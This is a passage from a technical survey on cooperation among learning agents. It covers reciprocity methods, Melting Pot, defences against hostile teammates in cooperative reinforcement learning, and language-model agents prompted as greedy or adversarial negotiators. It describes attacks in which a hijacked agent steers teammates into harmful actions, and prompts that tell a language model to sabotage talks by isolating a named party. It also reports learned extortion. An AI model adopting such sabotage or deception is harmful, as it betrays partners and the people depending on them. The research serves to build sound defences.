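| Best response | 5 | 1 | 3 | – |

An agent that always cooperates does well with copies of itself but earns less than the safety value with a defector. An agent that always defects is safe, but two copies of it earn 1 each when they could earn 3. An agent could meet the criteria for safety and for copies by recognising its copies and defecting against everyone else. It would then miss the chance to earn 3 with a tit-for-tat partner, which is why the target class is needed.

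Tit-for-tat falls short only with the unconditional cooperator, where it earns 3 and could earn 5. The criteria measure only the ego agent's own payoff, not the harm to its partner, so they require the agent to exploit such partners if the target class includes them. The agent has to defect at least once to learn that a partner never retaliates, and Loftin and Oliehoek's grim-trigger example shows that one wrong move can end cooperation permanently.

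In *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (2005), Powers and Shoham extended the criteria to partners that adapt to the ego agent but remember only a limited part of the game. Their algorithm comes provably close to a best response to such partners and guarantees a minimum payoff with any others. In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (2006), Powers, Shoham and Vu made the class of opponents an explicit parameter. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* later described this group's PCM(A) as the only algorithm then known to meet all three criteria against adaptive opponents in any repeated game.

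The criteria apply most directly to players who maximise their average reward over an unlimited number of rounds. These players are infinitely patient, and the threshold (T − 3)/(T − 1) is always below 1, so no rise in T would tempt them to defect. If partners are impatient, designers also have to consider whether a target class that was realistic under the old payoffs is still realistic under the new ones.

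### Learning when to punish

Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely produces tit-for-tat. Agents that each maximise their own return usually learn to defect unconditionally, because defection brings an immediate reward and the partner becomes less cooperative only later. If the agents share their rewards in training, they learn to cooperate unconditionally, and a defector can then exploit them.

Complex games may have no single action that counts as defection, so Baumann proposes a graded form of tit-for-tat. The ego agent maximises V₁ + αV₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the expected returns of the agent and its partner. The weight α runs from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation, much as Social Value Orientation runs from 0° to 45°. The agent sets α to its estimate of the weight its partner gives to the agent's return, perhaps with a small bonus to give the partner the benefit of the doubt.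 It therefore punishes its partner in proportion to any fall in the estimate and resumes cooperating as the estimate rises.

The agent can estimate this weight by applying Bayes' rule to its partner's actions, or from its own recent rewards. The reward-based estimate can go wrong when payoffs change. If a bad season halves what mutual cooperation earns, an agent that still expects the old payoffs will conclude that its partner has become less cooperative. It will then cooperate less, and a partner using the same rule will respond by cooperating less too. Baumann left experiments with the method to future work.

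The Coin Game is a standard test for learned reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich used it in 2017 in work on maintaining cooperation with deep reinforcement learning. Two players of different colours collect coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2. Both do best if each takes only coins of their own colour.

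Two earlier methods, LOLA and POLA, train an agent to anticipate how its partner will learn from it, but only over one or a few learning steps. A partner that learns for longer may find a way to exploit the agent. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, instead train the agent against an approximate best response, called the detective. Training repeats four steps:

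1. The detective plays against versions of the agent from different points in training, with slight random changes to their parameters, and learns to maximise its own return.
2. Before each move, the detective probes the agent. For every action it could take, it simulates short continuations of the game in which its later moves are random, and calculates how much it would earn. The results indicate, for example, whether taking the agent's coin would provoke retaliation.
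3. The agent plays the detective and learns to maximise its own return. Its update takes into account how a change in its policy would change the detective's actions, so it learns behaviour that makes the detective want to cooperate.
4. The agent also trains with a copy of itself. In a symmetric game, this has the same effect as sharing the reward.

Aghajohari and colleagues first tested the idea in a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the detective could search through all its possible moves. The agent learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying its partner's previous move. Without the fourth step, it learned to defect first and then copy its partner. Neither version can deter a defection in the final round, because no punishment can follow.

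In the Coin Game, the agent's neural network learns when to punish and when to forgive. Nobody can tell from its parameters what triggers either response, so the researchers had to test for exploitation. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a program that simulates many continuations against the agent before each move to approximate a best response. The program cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agents. Against POLA agents, it earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

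| Agent's return | With a copy of itself | With a partner that takes every coin it can |
|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always cooperate | 0.34 | −0.31 |

Neither learned agent is better on all of Powers and Shoham's criteria. Best Response Shaping cooperates almost fully with copies of itself, while POLA protects itself better against a partner that keeps defecting. Two players who take every coin roughly break even under the game's rules, so a return of −0.11 is also somewhat worse than the agent could get by defecting back.

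When the agents weren't trained with copies of themselves, they didn't cooperate with them and learned something close to extortion, exploiting the fact that a rational partner will put up with some defection. Tree search is a demanding test because it can simulate the agent's policy, which few real partners could do, but it is still an approximation and may miss some weaknesses. The Coin Game results for Best Response Shaping come from only three training runs, compared with six for POLA, and the method is not straightforward to extend beyond two players. The payoffs also stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show whether the learned punishments would still deter a partner with more to gain from defecting.

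### DRIVE: incentives that follow the rewards

Other methods let agents reward or penalise one another while they learn. Many use incentives of a fixed size, which may be too small after the payoffs change. In MATE, one such method, agents exchange tokens worth x. The tokens make mutual cooperation rational only if x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 0, −1, −2 and −3, so x must be at least 1. MATE's usual token is worth exactly 1, so scaling up all the payoffs even slightly makes it too small.

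The paper's own method, DRIVE, calculates incentives from differences between the agents' rewards:

1. After each step, an agent checks whether things went at least as well as it expected, given its reward and its prospects. If so, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current training period and sends back the difference.
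3. The agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own reward.
4. Every agent learns from its adjusted reward.

Suppose the ego agent defects and earns 5 while its partner cooperates and earns 0. If this has happened for the whole period, the partner's average is 0 and the partner sends back 0 − 5 = −5. The ego agent's adjusted reward is then 5 − 5 = 0, and its partner's is 0 + 5 = 5. This swaps their payoffs, so each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, earning 3 instead of 0 with a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 with a defector.

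An isolated defection gets a weaker response. If the partner's average is still 3 after a long period of mutual cooperation, the agent sends back −2, which leaves the defector with 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. The paper uses the average so that agents react to systematic exploitation and not to a single unlucky step.

The experiments covered a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and a 12-agent version of Harvest, an apple-collecting game similar to HarvestPatch. Each method had 20 training runs of 4,000 periods. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in both versions of the Coin Game and in Harvest. MATE was slightly more cooperative than DRIVE in Harvest and slightly less cooperative in the four-player Coin Game.

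The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways. In the first three, they raised it gradually to five times its original size, reduced it gradually to about 2% of the original, or multiplied it by 10 and then by a little more at intervals. In the fourth, the scale moved up and down while shrinking towards zero. DRIVE's cooperation barely changed under the first three. In the fourth, it dipped whenever the rewards almost vanished, then recovered.

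The other incentive methods were less reliable. MATE became much less cooperative in every case except Harvest with gradually rising rewards, and it sometimes did worse than agents without incentives. LIO, whose agents learn what incentives to give, maintained its performance in the four-player Coin Game but did worse elsewhere. The agents without incentives were unaffected because their learning algorithm normalises returns, which cancels any change of scale.

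All four changes multiply every player's payoffs by the same factor, apart from a tiny constant in the last one. Rescaling leaves the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) unchanged, so the experiments do not include the kind of change that ended cooperation in the earlier example. They mainly show that incentives of a fixed size are fragile. The experiments did not test a rise in T alone, but in theory DRIVE copes with that too, because the payoff swap makes cooperation the better choice as long as T > R > P > S.

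DRIVE depends heavily on partners who follow its rules. In a two-player game, a defector that never reports its reward receives no response, so it keeps the full payoff of 5 (T) while its partner gets 0 (S). The paper's own payoff table shows that an honest defector would drop to S, which gives a selfish partner a good reason to stay silent. The paper nevertheless argues that a silent defector gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of reciprocity.

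Larger groups offer some protection, because one truthful neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its reward, and adding more neighbours doesn't dilute the penalty. But under the same rule, a single false report can penalise a cooperative agent. If two neighbours truthfully report a difference of 0 and a third falsely reports −5, the agent's reward of 3 becomes −2. The paper acknowledges that false reports could undermine cooperation, and that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish agents that always defect and never send requests.

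DRIVE therefore suits a designer who controls how all the agents learn, but it is much less useful against an outside partner who wants to exploit them. The kind of punishment that Best Response Shaping learns doesn't require the partner to follow a protocol, but it works only if the partner notices it and cares enough about future rewards.

### Melting Pot: testing agents in unfamiliar company

In the DRIVE experiments, all agents in a group learned by the same method and trained together. The Melting Pot test suite instead pairs agents with partners they did not train with, and it supplied the held-out partners for Madhushani and colleagues and for Villin and colleagues. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets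 and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and over 250 scenarios.

Each scenario tests a focal population of agents in a game with a background population they have never met. Focal agents may train in the game without limit, but not with the background agents, and they can't continue training during the test. Some background agents follow conditional strategies. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, for example, one kind cleans only if others are cleaning.

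In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, which tests whether their cooperation survives the arrival of a few strangers. In visitor mode, focal agents are the minority and may have to adapt to the background agents' conventions. In the berry-growing game Allelopathic Harvest, for example, berries of one colour ripen faster the more of the field they occupy, so a field of a single colour ripens three times as fast as one split evenly between three. One scenario places four focal players, who earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, among twelve background players who tend to plant green. The focal players do best to accept green, even though red berries earn them more.

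Another mode, universalisation, fills every position with copies of one focal policy. It can expose agents that rely on others to do part of the work. In a chemistry game, for example, agents trained with one method scored well with their training partners and in other scenarios but badly with copies of themselves, because some had learned specialised roles.

The main score is the focal per-capita return. If a scenario has m focal players and player i earns Rᵢ, then

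focal per-capita return = (1/m) Σᵢ Rᵢ, over focal players only

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial versions of three learning algorithms. Selfish agents maximised their own reward, while prosocial agents maximised the group's average reward. In the Stag Hunt game, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but scored much closer to random play in the test scenarios. These prosocial agents had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

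Selfish agents again did better overall in the larger suite, but prosocial ones did best in several dilemmas, including the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The case against prosocial training in the Stag Hunt therefore seems to depend on the scenarios or details of training. Both reports conclude that a successful agent must balance self-interest and prosociality according to the situation.

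Scaling the scores can make agents look better than they are. Melting Pot normally scales scores so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. In its version of the Coin Game, agents that act at random do so badly that every trained agent looks good by comparison, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, random agents scored highest because they stayed out of the way of competent background cooks, while trained agents interfered.

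A high focal return can also hide harm to others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, a focal player who meets an unconditional cooperator scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so the measure favours defection. But defecting cuts the cooperator's payoff from 3 to 0 and the pair's total from 6 to 5. The measure can also hide unfairness within the focal group, since it is the same whether two focal players earn 3 each or one earns 6 and the other nothing.

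Agapiou and colleagues defend the focal return as a main score because obvious alternatives don't work in every game. The total return of all players, for instance, is always zero in a zero-sum game. Both reports also suggest measuring the background players' average return and how equal their returns are. Leibo and colleagues did this for the visitor scenarios, excluding purely competitive games. On average, background players earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, although the prosocial agents had lower focal scores overall.

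The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' average return but made returns slightly less equal among those players, probably because not every background player found a prosocial agent to exploit.

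## Teammates that attack the team

An agent can deter a selfish partner in a social dilemma by making cooperation more rewarding than defection. This doesn't work on a teammate whose only aim is to lower the team's reward. That teammate loses nothing when cooperation breaks down, so the rest of the team can only limit the damage.

### What a hostile teammate controls

In the usual version of this threat, several agents train together with a shared reward, and an attacker then takes over one or more of them. The others keep the policies they learned in training. If the attacker controls one agent, it looks for the policy ρ that solves

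min over ρ of J(ρ, π)

where π stands for the policies of the remaining members. These policies no longer change, so the attacker can treat the other agents as part of the environment and find a damaging policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. The hostile member might be a hijacked robot, a malicious machine in a shared computing cluster or a language model that negotiates in bad faith. Training partners that sabotage themselves behave in much the same way, but they are an unwanted by-product of training, whereas here the hostile behaviour is the danger that the team has to withstand.

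A hostile teammate can take only the actions open to any member. It harms the others through what it does, what it doesn't do and how they react to it. Corrupting observations is a different attack, in which the attacker alters what a loyal agent sees so that the agent chooses a harmful action. This requires access to the agent's inputs and often to its network's parameters, neither of which a hostile teammate needs.

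### How much damage one member can do

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked one agent in a StarCraft II team trained with QMIX, a method that combines the agents' individual value estimates into an estimate for the whole team. They first used reinforcement learning to find which of this agent's actions would hurt the team most, then altered its observations just enough to make it choose those actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. They found that altering the observations did almost as much harm as controlling the agent's actions directly, so the result is also relevant to hostile teammates. However, the same agent does much of this damage even when it acts at random. The paper gives a figure of 3.4% for that case, apparently the team's win rate.

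*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack, Adversarial Minority Influence, in which the attacker controls one agent and doesn't alter observations. The attacker can't choose which agent it controls, and it doesn't know the other agents' parameters or rewards. During training it sees the full state of the game and its own reward, but during the attack it sees only its agent's local observations.

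The adversary learns to make its teammates behave badly, which can do more harm than refusing to help. To measure the adversary's influence, the method starts from mutual information, which is how much its action reveals about a teammate's next action. The method keeps only the part that reflects the adversary's effect on the teammate, because the adversary could raise the rest by picking actions that fit what the teammate was about to do anyway. A second agent learns which action by each teammate would hurt the team most in the long run, and the adversary learns to steer them towards those actions.

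The attack succeeded in StarCraft II, against simulated robots from the Multi-agent MuJoCo benchmark, and against a swarm of real robots. For the swarm, Li and colleagues trained the adversary in simulation and ran it unchanged on a physical robot. They describe this as the first successful attack on a real robot swarm.

How much an adversarial member hurts a team depends on the game. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) took teams trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and replaced one member with an adversary that minimises the team's reward. In Level-Based Foraging, the reward of a five-agent team fell from about 0.73 to 0.48. A five-agent StarCraft team won 96% of its games without the adversary and none with it. A ten-agent team's win rate fell from 100% to 46%, so larger teams may cope better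 with one adversarial member.

An attacker might also target the methods that help agents learn to cooperate. A preliminary draft, Fujimoto and Pedersen's *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021), considers three such methods inspired by human social reasoning. In one, agents maintain a public belief, a probability distribution over everyone's private information that they update from the actions they can all see. The experiment uses a trading game in which two players each hold one of 12 items and exchange one message. Both earn 1 if they then request the same swap. Groups that trained normally reached the best policy almost every time within 1,000 episodes. When Fujimoto and Pedersen perturbed the beliefs during training, the groups did not converge on that policy, and larger perturbations lowered their returns further. The attack requires access to the agents' parameters during training,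 so the experiment doesn't show what a teammate could achieve through its actions alone.

### When relying on a teammate pays

Suppose that relying on a teammate earns 10 if it is loyal and −10 if it is hostile, and that working alone earns 2 either way. If the teammate is hostile with probability p, relying on it earns on average

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

This is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4. An agent trained for the worst case prepares for a teammate that is certainly hostile, so it learns to work alone. In a loyal team, it then earns 2 instead of 10.

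| Probability that the teammate is hostile | Always rely | Always work alone | Rely only on loyal teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 2 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 2 | 5.2 |

When attacks are rare, working alone loses a lot of reward, and knowing exactly who is hostile improves little on trusting everyone. That knowledge helps most around the threshold. At 0.3, it adds 3.6 to the reward from the better of the two fixed rules, compared with 0.6 at 0.05.

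### Training in mixed teams

The simplest defence is to let agents practise in teams that contain hostile members. In ARTS, the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, give every position in the team two policies. A protagonist tries to raise the team's reward and an antagonist tries to lower it, so the two sides play a zero-sum game. Each training episode has three steps:

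1. Choose a fixed share of the positions at random and fill them with antagonists. Protagonists fill the rest.
2. Play an episode. The antagonists can tell who is on which side, but the protagonists cannot.
3. Update the protagonists that took part to earn more reward, and the antagonists to reduce it.

This scheme needs only 2N policies for a team of N agents, because it does not train a separate hostile team for every possible combination of failures. After training, the antagonists can be test partners for other teams. Phan and colleagues report that ARTS made teams more resilient in a simulated factory.

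Training with a fixed share of antagonists assumes a value for p. In a team of four with one antagonist, each protagonist has one hostile agent among its three teammates, so p is about 0.33. With the payoffs above, the protagonist should rely on its teammates. With two antagonists, p is about 0.67 and it should work alone. A designer who sets the wrong share can therefore train agents to rely on teammates when they should work alone, or the reverse.

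RADAR, from *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), draws the share of antagonists at random every ten episodes, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. It updates the protagonists and antagonists in alternate phases. Most methods that train agents with a central estimate of the team's value need a fixed team size. RADAR works with any number of agents because it adds up separate estimates for the protagonists, Σᵢ Qᵢ, and does the same for the antagonists with the reward reversed.

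Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in a predator–prey game with four or eight predators and in a factory with 4 or 16 agents, using 20 training runs per method. They recorded each method's lowest score across several tests. In these tests, either unfamiliar cooperative agents made up half of the team, or antagonists made up a quarter, half or three quarters of it. RADAR had the best worst-case score in every setting except the smaller predator–prey game, where methods trained only for cooperation did about as well. The results probably overstate RADAR's lead somewhat, because versions of RADAR also produced the test agents.

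The methods trained only for cooperation did especially badly in the larger factory, whereas the larger StarCraft team coped better than the smaller one. These findings are compatible because every StarCraft team had one hostile member, while the number of hostile agents in the factory grew with the size of the team.

Assuming that everyone is hostile worked worst. M3DDPG, in which each agent treats all its teammates as adversaries, came last in every setting. In the factory, a version of RADAR with a single protagonist per team improved fastest at first, then declined as the antagonists learned to block it. Minimax Return failed in foraging for the same reason.

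### Beliefs about who is hostile

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds an explicit estimate of which teammates are hostile, which ARTS and RADAR lack. A Byzantine failure, a term from distributed computing, means that a component may behave in any way and the others don't know which one has failed. The paper treats each agent's loyalty as a hidden type θ, which is 0 for a loyal agent and 1 for a hostile one, and stays the same throughout an episode.

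Li and colleagues argue that earlier robust methods, including ARTS and RADAR, look for what game theorists call an ex ante solution. The team picks the policy π with the highest average value before it has seen anything:

max over π of E over p(θ) of [min over ρ of V(π, ρ, θ)]

Here p(θ) is the prior probability of each combination of types, and V is the team's expected return. The paper's ex interim solution replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the agent's belief after observing the history H. In the resulting equilibrium, every loyal agent does the best it can given its current belief, beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and the hostile agent does as much harm as possible.

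The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists in finite games, though the agents may have to randomise. It also proves that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst-case adversary. This second proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth, which can happen only if a hostile agent behaves differently from a loyal one. An agent that acts loyally until one decisive moment reveals nothing before then, so the theorem guarantees little for short games.

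In each training episode, at most one agent is hostile. The algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, trains three things together:

1. A neural network that estimates from an agent's own history who is hostile. Exact use of Bayes' rule would require the other agents' policies, which are unavailable after training, so the network learns from the true types instead.
2. Loyal policies that take this estimate as an extra input and learn to raise the team's reward.
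3. A hostile policy that learns to lower it. It learns faster than the loyal policies, so it stays close to the worst case for the current team.

In a small matrix game, Level-Based Foraging and StarCraft, the researchers trained a new adversary against each position in each finished team. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack and did about as well as a version that knew the agents' true types. When every teammate was loyal, it scored about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Averaged over several kinds of disturbance, including random teammates and noisy observations, EIR-MAPPO's reward was higher than the other methods' by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft.

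Recordings of the StarCraft games show how hostile units misled their teammates. With two of the other methods, a hostile unit walked away from the fight and two loyal units followed it, leaving the last loyal unit to face three opponents. Under ex ante training, a hostile unit moved forward as a helpful teammate would. Two damaged units retreated as if it would cover them, and the enemy destroyed a weaker teammate. Units trained with EIR-MAPPO concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time, and healthy units shielded damaged ones.

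EIR-MAPPO also withstood corrupted observations, which were absent from its training. RMAAC, which was designed for corrupted observations, did not withstand hostile actions. Li and colleagues explain that a false observation harms the team only by changing what an agent does, so a defence against bad actions also protects against false observations.

### Adversaries with unknown objectives

A hostile teammate need not want to do the greatest possible harm. It may be pursuing some other goal, trying to avoid detection or merely malfunctioning, and a team trained only against the worst case may respond badly. Kazari and Dán therefore let a hostile agent maximise any reward function, which the others cannot observe. Since nobody can train against infinitely many adversaries, the researchers sort them by severity. They first train an ordinary loyal team as a reference, then define

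severity = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

where V_max is the return of the reference team when all its members are loyal, V is its return under the attack, and V_min is its return under the worst attack on the same member. If these returns are 100, 80 and 20, the severity is 0.25.

With four levels, this attack falls in level 1, which covers severities up to 0.25. The reference team earns at least 80 against any attack in that level, and no team can earn more than 100. A policy that maximises its worst return within the level therefore has a regret of at most 20. If all attacks formed a single group, the bound would be 80. Both bounds assume that the agents see the full state and that each policy is matched to the right level and the right hostile member.

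The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best available given its beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Such a policy minimises Bayesian regret, the average shortfall from the best response to each possible adversary. The training method, BATPAL, approximates it as follows:

1. Train the reference team with MAPPO.
2. For each severity level, train an adversary that lowers the current team's reward as far as it can, while its effect on the reference team stays within that level. Each adversary thus has to play with both teams.
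3. Train a network to infer which teammate is hostile, if any, and at what level.
4. Train the team with this belief as an input, alongside the adversaries.

The adversaries in step 2 matter more than variety alone. When Kazari and Dán replaced them with four fixed adversaries that varied in severity and in how easy they were to detect, the five-agent StarCraft team's win rate against an unfamiliar reward-minimising adversary fell from 72% to 42%. Without the belief, the win rate was 33%. Giving the policy the true severity level instead of the belief produced a win rate of only 34%, because equally severe attacks can call for different responses.

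### What robustness costs a loyal team

The same experiments measured how much each defence reduces performance when no teammate is hostile. RAP trains against a population of adversaries, and Generalized Maxmin trains against adversaries of adjustable strength. In the Spread game, three agents must cover three landmarks. The "attacked" columns average the results for three adversaries that were not used to train any of the methods in the table. Scores in foraging and Spread are rescaled, and those in StarCraft are win rates for the team of five.

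| | Foraging, loyal | Foraging, attacked | Spread, loyal | Spread, attacked | StarCraft, loyal | StarCraft, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no defence | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| RAP | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Generalized Maxmin | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.60 | **0.98** | 0.30 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| BATPAL | **1.00** | **0.49** | **1.00** | **0.73** | **0.98** | **0.65** |

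In foraging, EIR-MAPPO and RAP earned less than undefended MAPPO when all teammates were loyal, and slightly less even under attack. Rescaling the scores makes the loss in loyal teams look larger than it is. A score of 0 stands for a reward of 0.40 and a score of 1 for 0.74, so the loyal EIR-MAPPO team earned about 0.60, 18% less than the loyal MAPPO team's reward of about 0.73. RAP's loss was about 12%. In StarCraft, the defences barely reduced the performance of loyal teams, and all of them helped under attack.

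The trust threshold may explain why the loss in performance varies. Distrust greatly reduces an agent's reward where working alone earns much less than working in a team, but has little effect where the cautious action is nearly as good as the trusting one. EIR-MAPPO's results also differ between the two papers. Its developers found that it did not reduce the performance of loyal teams in foraging, but they used a larger grid with four agents and three food items, while Kazari and Dán used five agents and ten items. A method's developers may also tune it better than developers of competing methods do.

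Robust training does not always reduce performance under normal conditions. BATPAL's loyal teams matched or beat MAPPO's in all three games in the table. With unfamiliar cooperative partners, RADAR did slightly worse than purely cooperative methods in three of its four settings but came first in the 16-agent factory. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026), which studies changes in the environment rather than hostile teammates, found that robust training sometimes even raised rewards in the original environment. It also found that, in a StarCraft test with noisy observations, strengthening the robustness setting increased the gain in win rate up to a point and then reduced it.

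### Strangers who may be hostile

The loyal agents in all these training schemes learn together, so they share conventions. A teammate that departs from those conventions is therefore suspect. An ad hoc team has no such baseline, because a loyal stranger may also behave unexpectedly.

Hostile teammates are harder to detect when loyal ones have unfamiliar habits. Suppose that 10% of teammates are hostile and that a hostile teammate blocks the corridor in 80% of rounds, while a loyal teammate with familiar habits blocks it by accident in 20%. After one blocked round, the probability of hostility is 0.31, and after two it is 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.4. But suppose that loyal strangers often go round the kitchen the other way and so block the corridor in 60% of rounds. The agent then needs seven blocked rounds in a row to reach the threshold. If the stranger is hostile, the agent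 loses 12 points compared with working alone in every round it trusts them. If it lowers its threshold to avoid this loss, it will abandon many loyal strangers whose convention it could have learned.

In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) attribute the lack of research on adversarial teammates to the field's assumption that all agents cooperate fully. They add that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner who merely lacks skill, and that the field has no agreed definition of success when some partners are likely to work against the group. To test agents in this setting, researchers would have to specify how often adversaries join, how varied they are and how the reward accounts for them.

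Fujimoto and colleagues cite only one earlier study, Shafipour and Fallah's *Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary*. In it, seven agents collect items on a grid. Five follow fixed rules to choose their next item, one is an adversary that blocks access to items, and one is a learner that doesn't know the others' roles. The learner keeps a set of guesses about each teammate's rule, range of vision and skill, and checks them whenever the teammate collects something. If none of its guesses about a teammate has a recorded success, the learner raises a suspicion counter and treats that teammate as the adversary.

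In 100 runs per setting, this method identified the adversary more accurately than a standard particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses. Its errors became rarer as the number of items grew, and the team finished sooner. But the learner knew in advance the two rules that a loyal teammate might follow. A loyal robot that followed a third rule could fit none of the learner's guesses, and the learner would then mistake it for the adversary.

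## Language-model agents with greedy or hostile partners

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually create a hostile teammate by rewarding it for the team's losses. With a language model, they can write a partner's aim into the prompt, so the same model can play a fair partner in one game and a saboteur in the next. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so researchers have to check whether the model pursues that aim.

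Because language models can talk, a hostile agent can argue, break promises and turn the others against one member of the group, in addition to any harm it does through its moves. A reinforcement learning agent cooperates because cooperation earned reward while it practised the game, but a language model may cooperate because its developers trained it to be agreeable, or because the prompt makes an even split look like the expected answer. It may then keep cooperating even when its partner or the payoffs make cooperation pointless.

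### A saboteur in a negotiation

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which six agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. They must settle five issues, which allow 720 possible deals. Each agent has secret scores for the options and a minimum total score it should accept. The most an agent can score from a deal is 100. One agent leads the project, and another funds it and has a veto. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five agents, including these two. Only 55 deals succeed, and 12 of them meet all six minimums.

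The agents speak in random order for 24 turns and see only the last six messages. Each reasons in a private scratchpad before it speaks. The leader then proposes the final deal. The prompt gives each agent one of three attitudes, which the others don't know:

- A compromising agent prefers any deal above its minimum to no deal, and tries to accommodate the others.
- A greedy agent tries to maximise its own score but still wants a deal.
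- An adversarial agent scores more if the talks fail than any deal could give it. Its prompt suggests isolating one party by pushing for deals that this party will oppose and others might support. In the targeted version, the prompt names the victim.

To check whether agents followed these instructions, Abdelnabi and colleagues scored every deal d that an agent i proposed in two ways:

own score = Sᵢ(d)

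collective score = (1/6) Σⱼ Sⱼ(d), over all six agents

GPT-4 agents proposed deals that fit their instructions, although the prompts didn't specify which deals to propose. Greedy agents raised their own score and kept the collective score fairly high. Adversarial agents also scored high individually, but their collective score was low. GPT-3.5 agents showed no such pattern. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

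| Agents | Successful final deals | Final deals satisfying all six |
|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 33% |
| One greedy agent that wants limits on the project | 57% | 30% |
| Two greedy agents that benefit from the project | 65% | 15% |
| Greedy leader | 27% | 9% |
| One adversarial agent, untargeted | 63% | – |
| One adversarial agent, targeted | 58% | – |

A greedy leader did by far the most damage, since the leader writes the final deal. The effect of the adversarial agents is less certain. Each experiment had only 20 runs, so a drop from 81% to 63% could plausibly be due to chance. Success is also harder to reach with an adversary, because the deal must satisfy all five of the other agents. When everyone compromises, a deal can succeed even if it fails to satisfy any one of four agents. Some of the drop might therefore occur even if the adversary did nothing.

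An incompetent agent can do as much harm as a hostile one. When GPT-3.5 played the leader and GPT-4 played the other five agents, the success rate fell to 50%.

An adversary with no particular victim made proposals that went so clearly against the majority that the other agents often repeated the majority's position. An adversary with a named victim did better, especially if its preferences were close to those of the leader and the funder and it could form a coalition with them. The victim then scored lower in the final deal. When other agents compromised with a greedy agent, the final deal could also favour the greedy agent at the expense of the others or the leader.

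GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so these success rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The design is still useful because the hidden scores show who gains and loses from each proposal.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger test of agents with unfamiliar partners, a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent. The teams wrote the code around the language model, such as its memory, calculations and prompts, but they all used the same model, Gemma 2, a small model with nine billion parameters.

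Concordia is a simulation that runs in text. Agents describe what they want to do, and a program called the Game Master decides what happens. A language model then turns the outcome into a score. There were five games:

- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but those who keep working earn money in the meantime.
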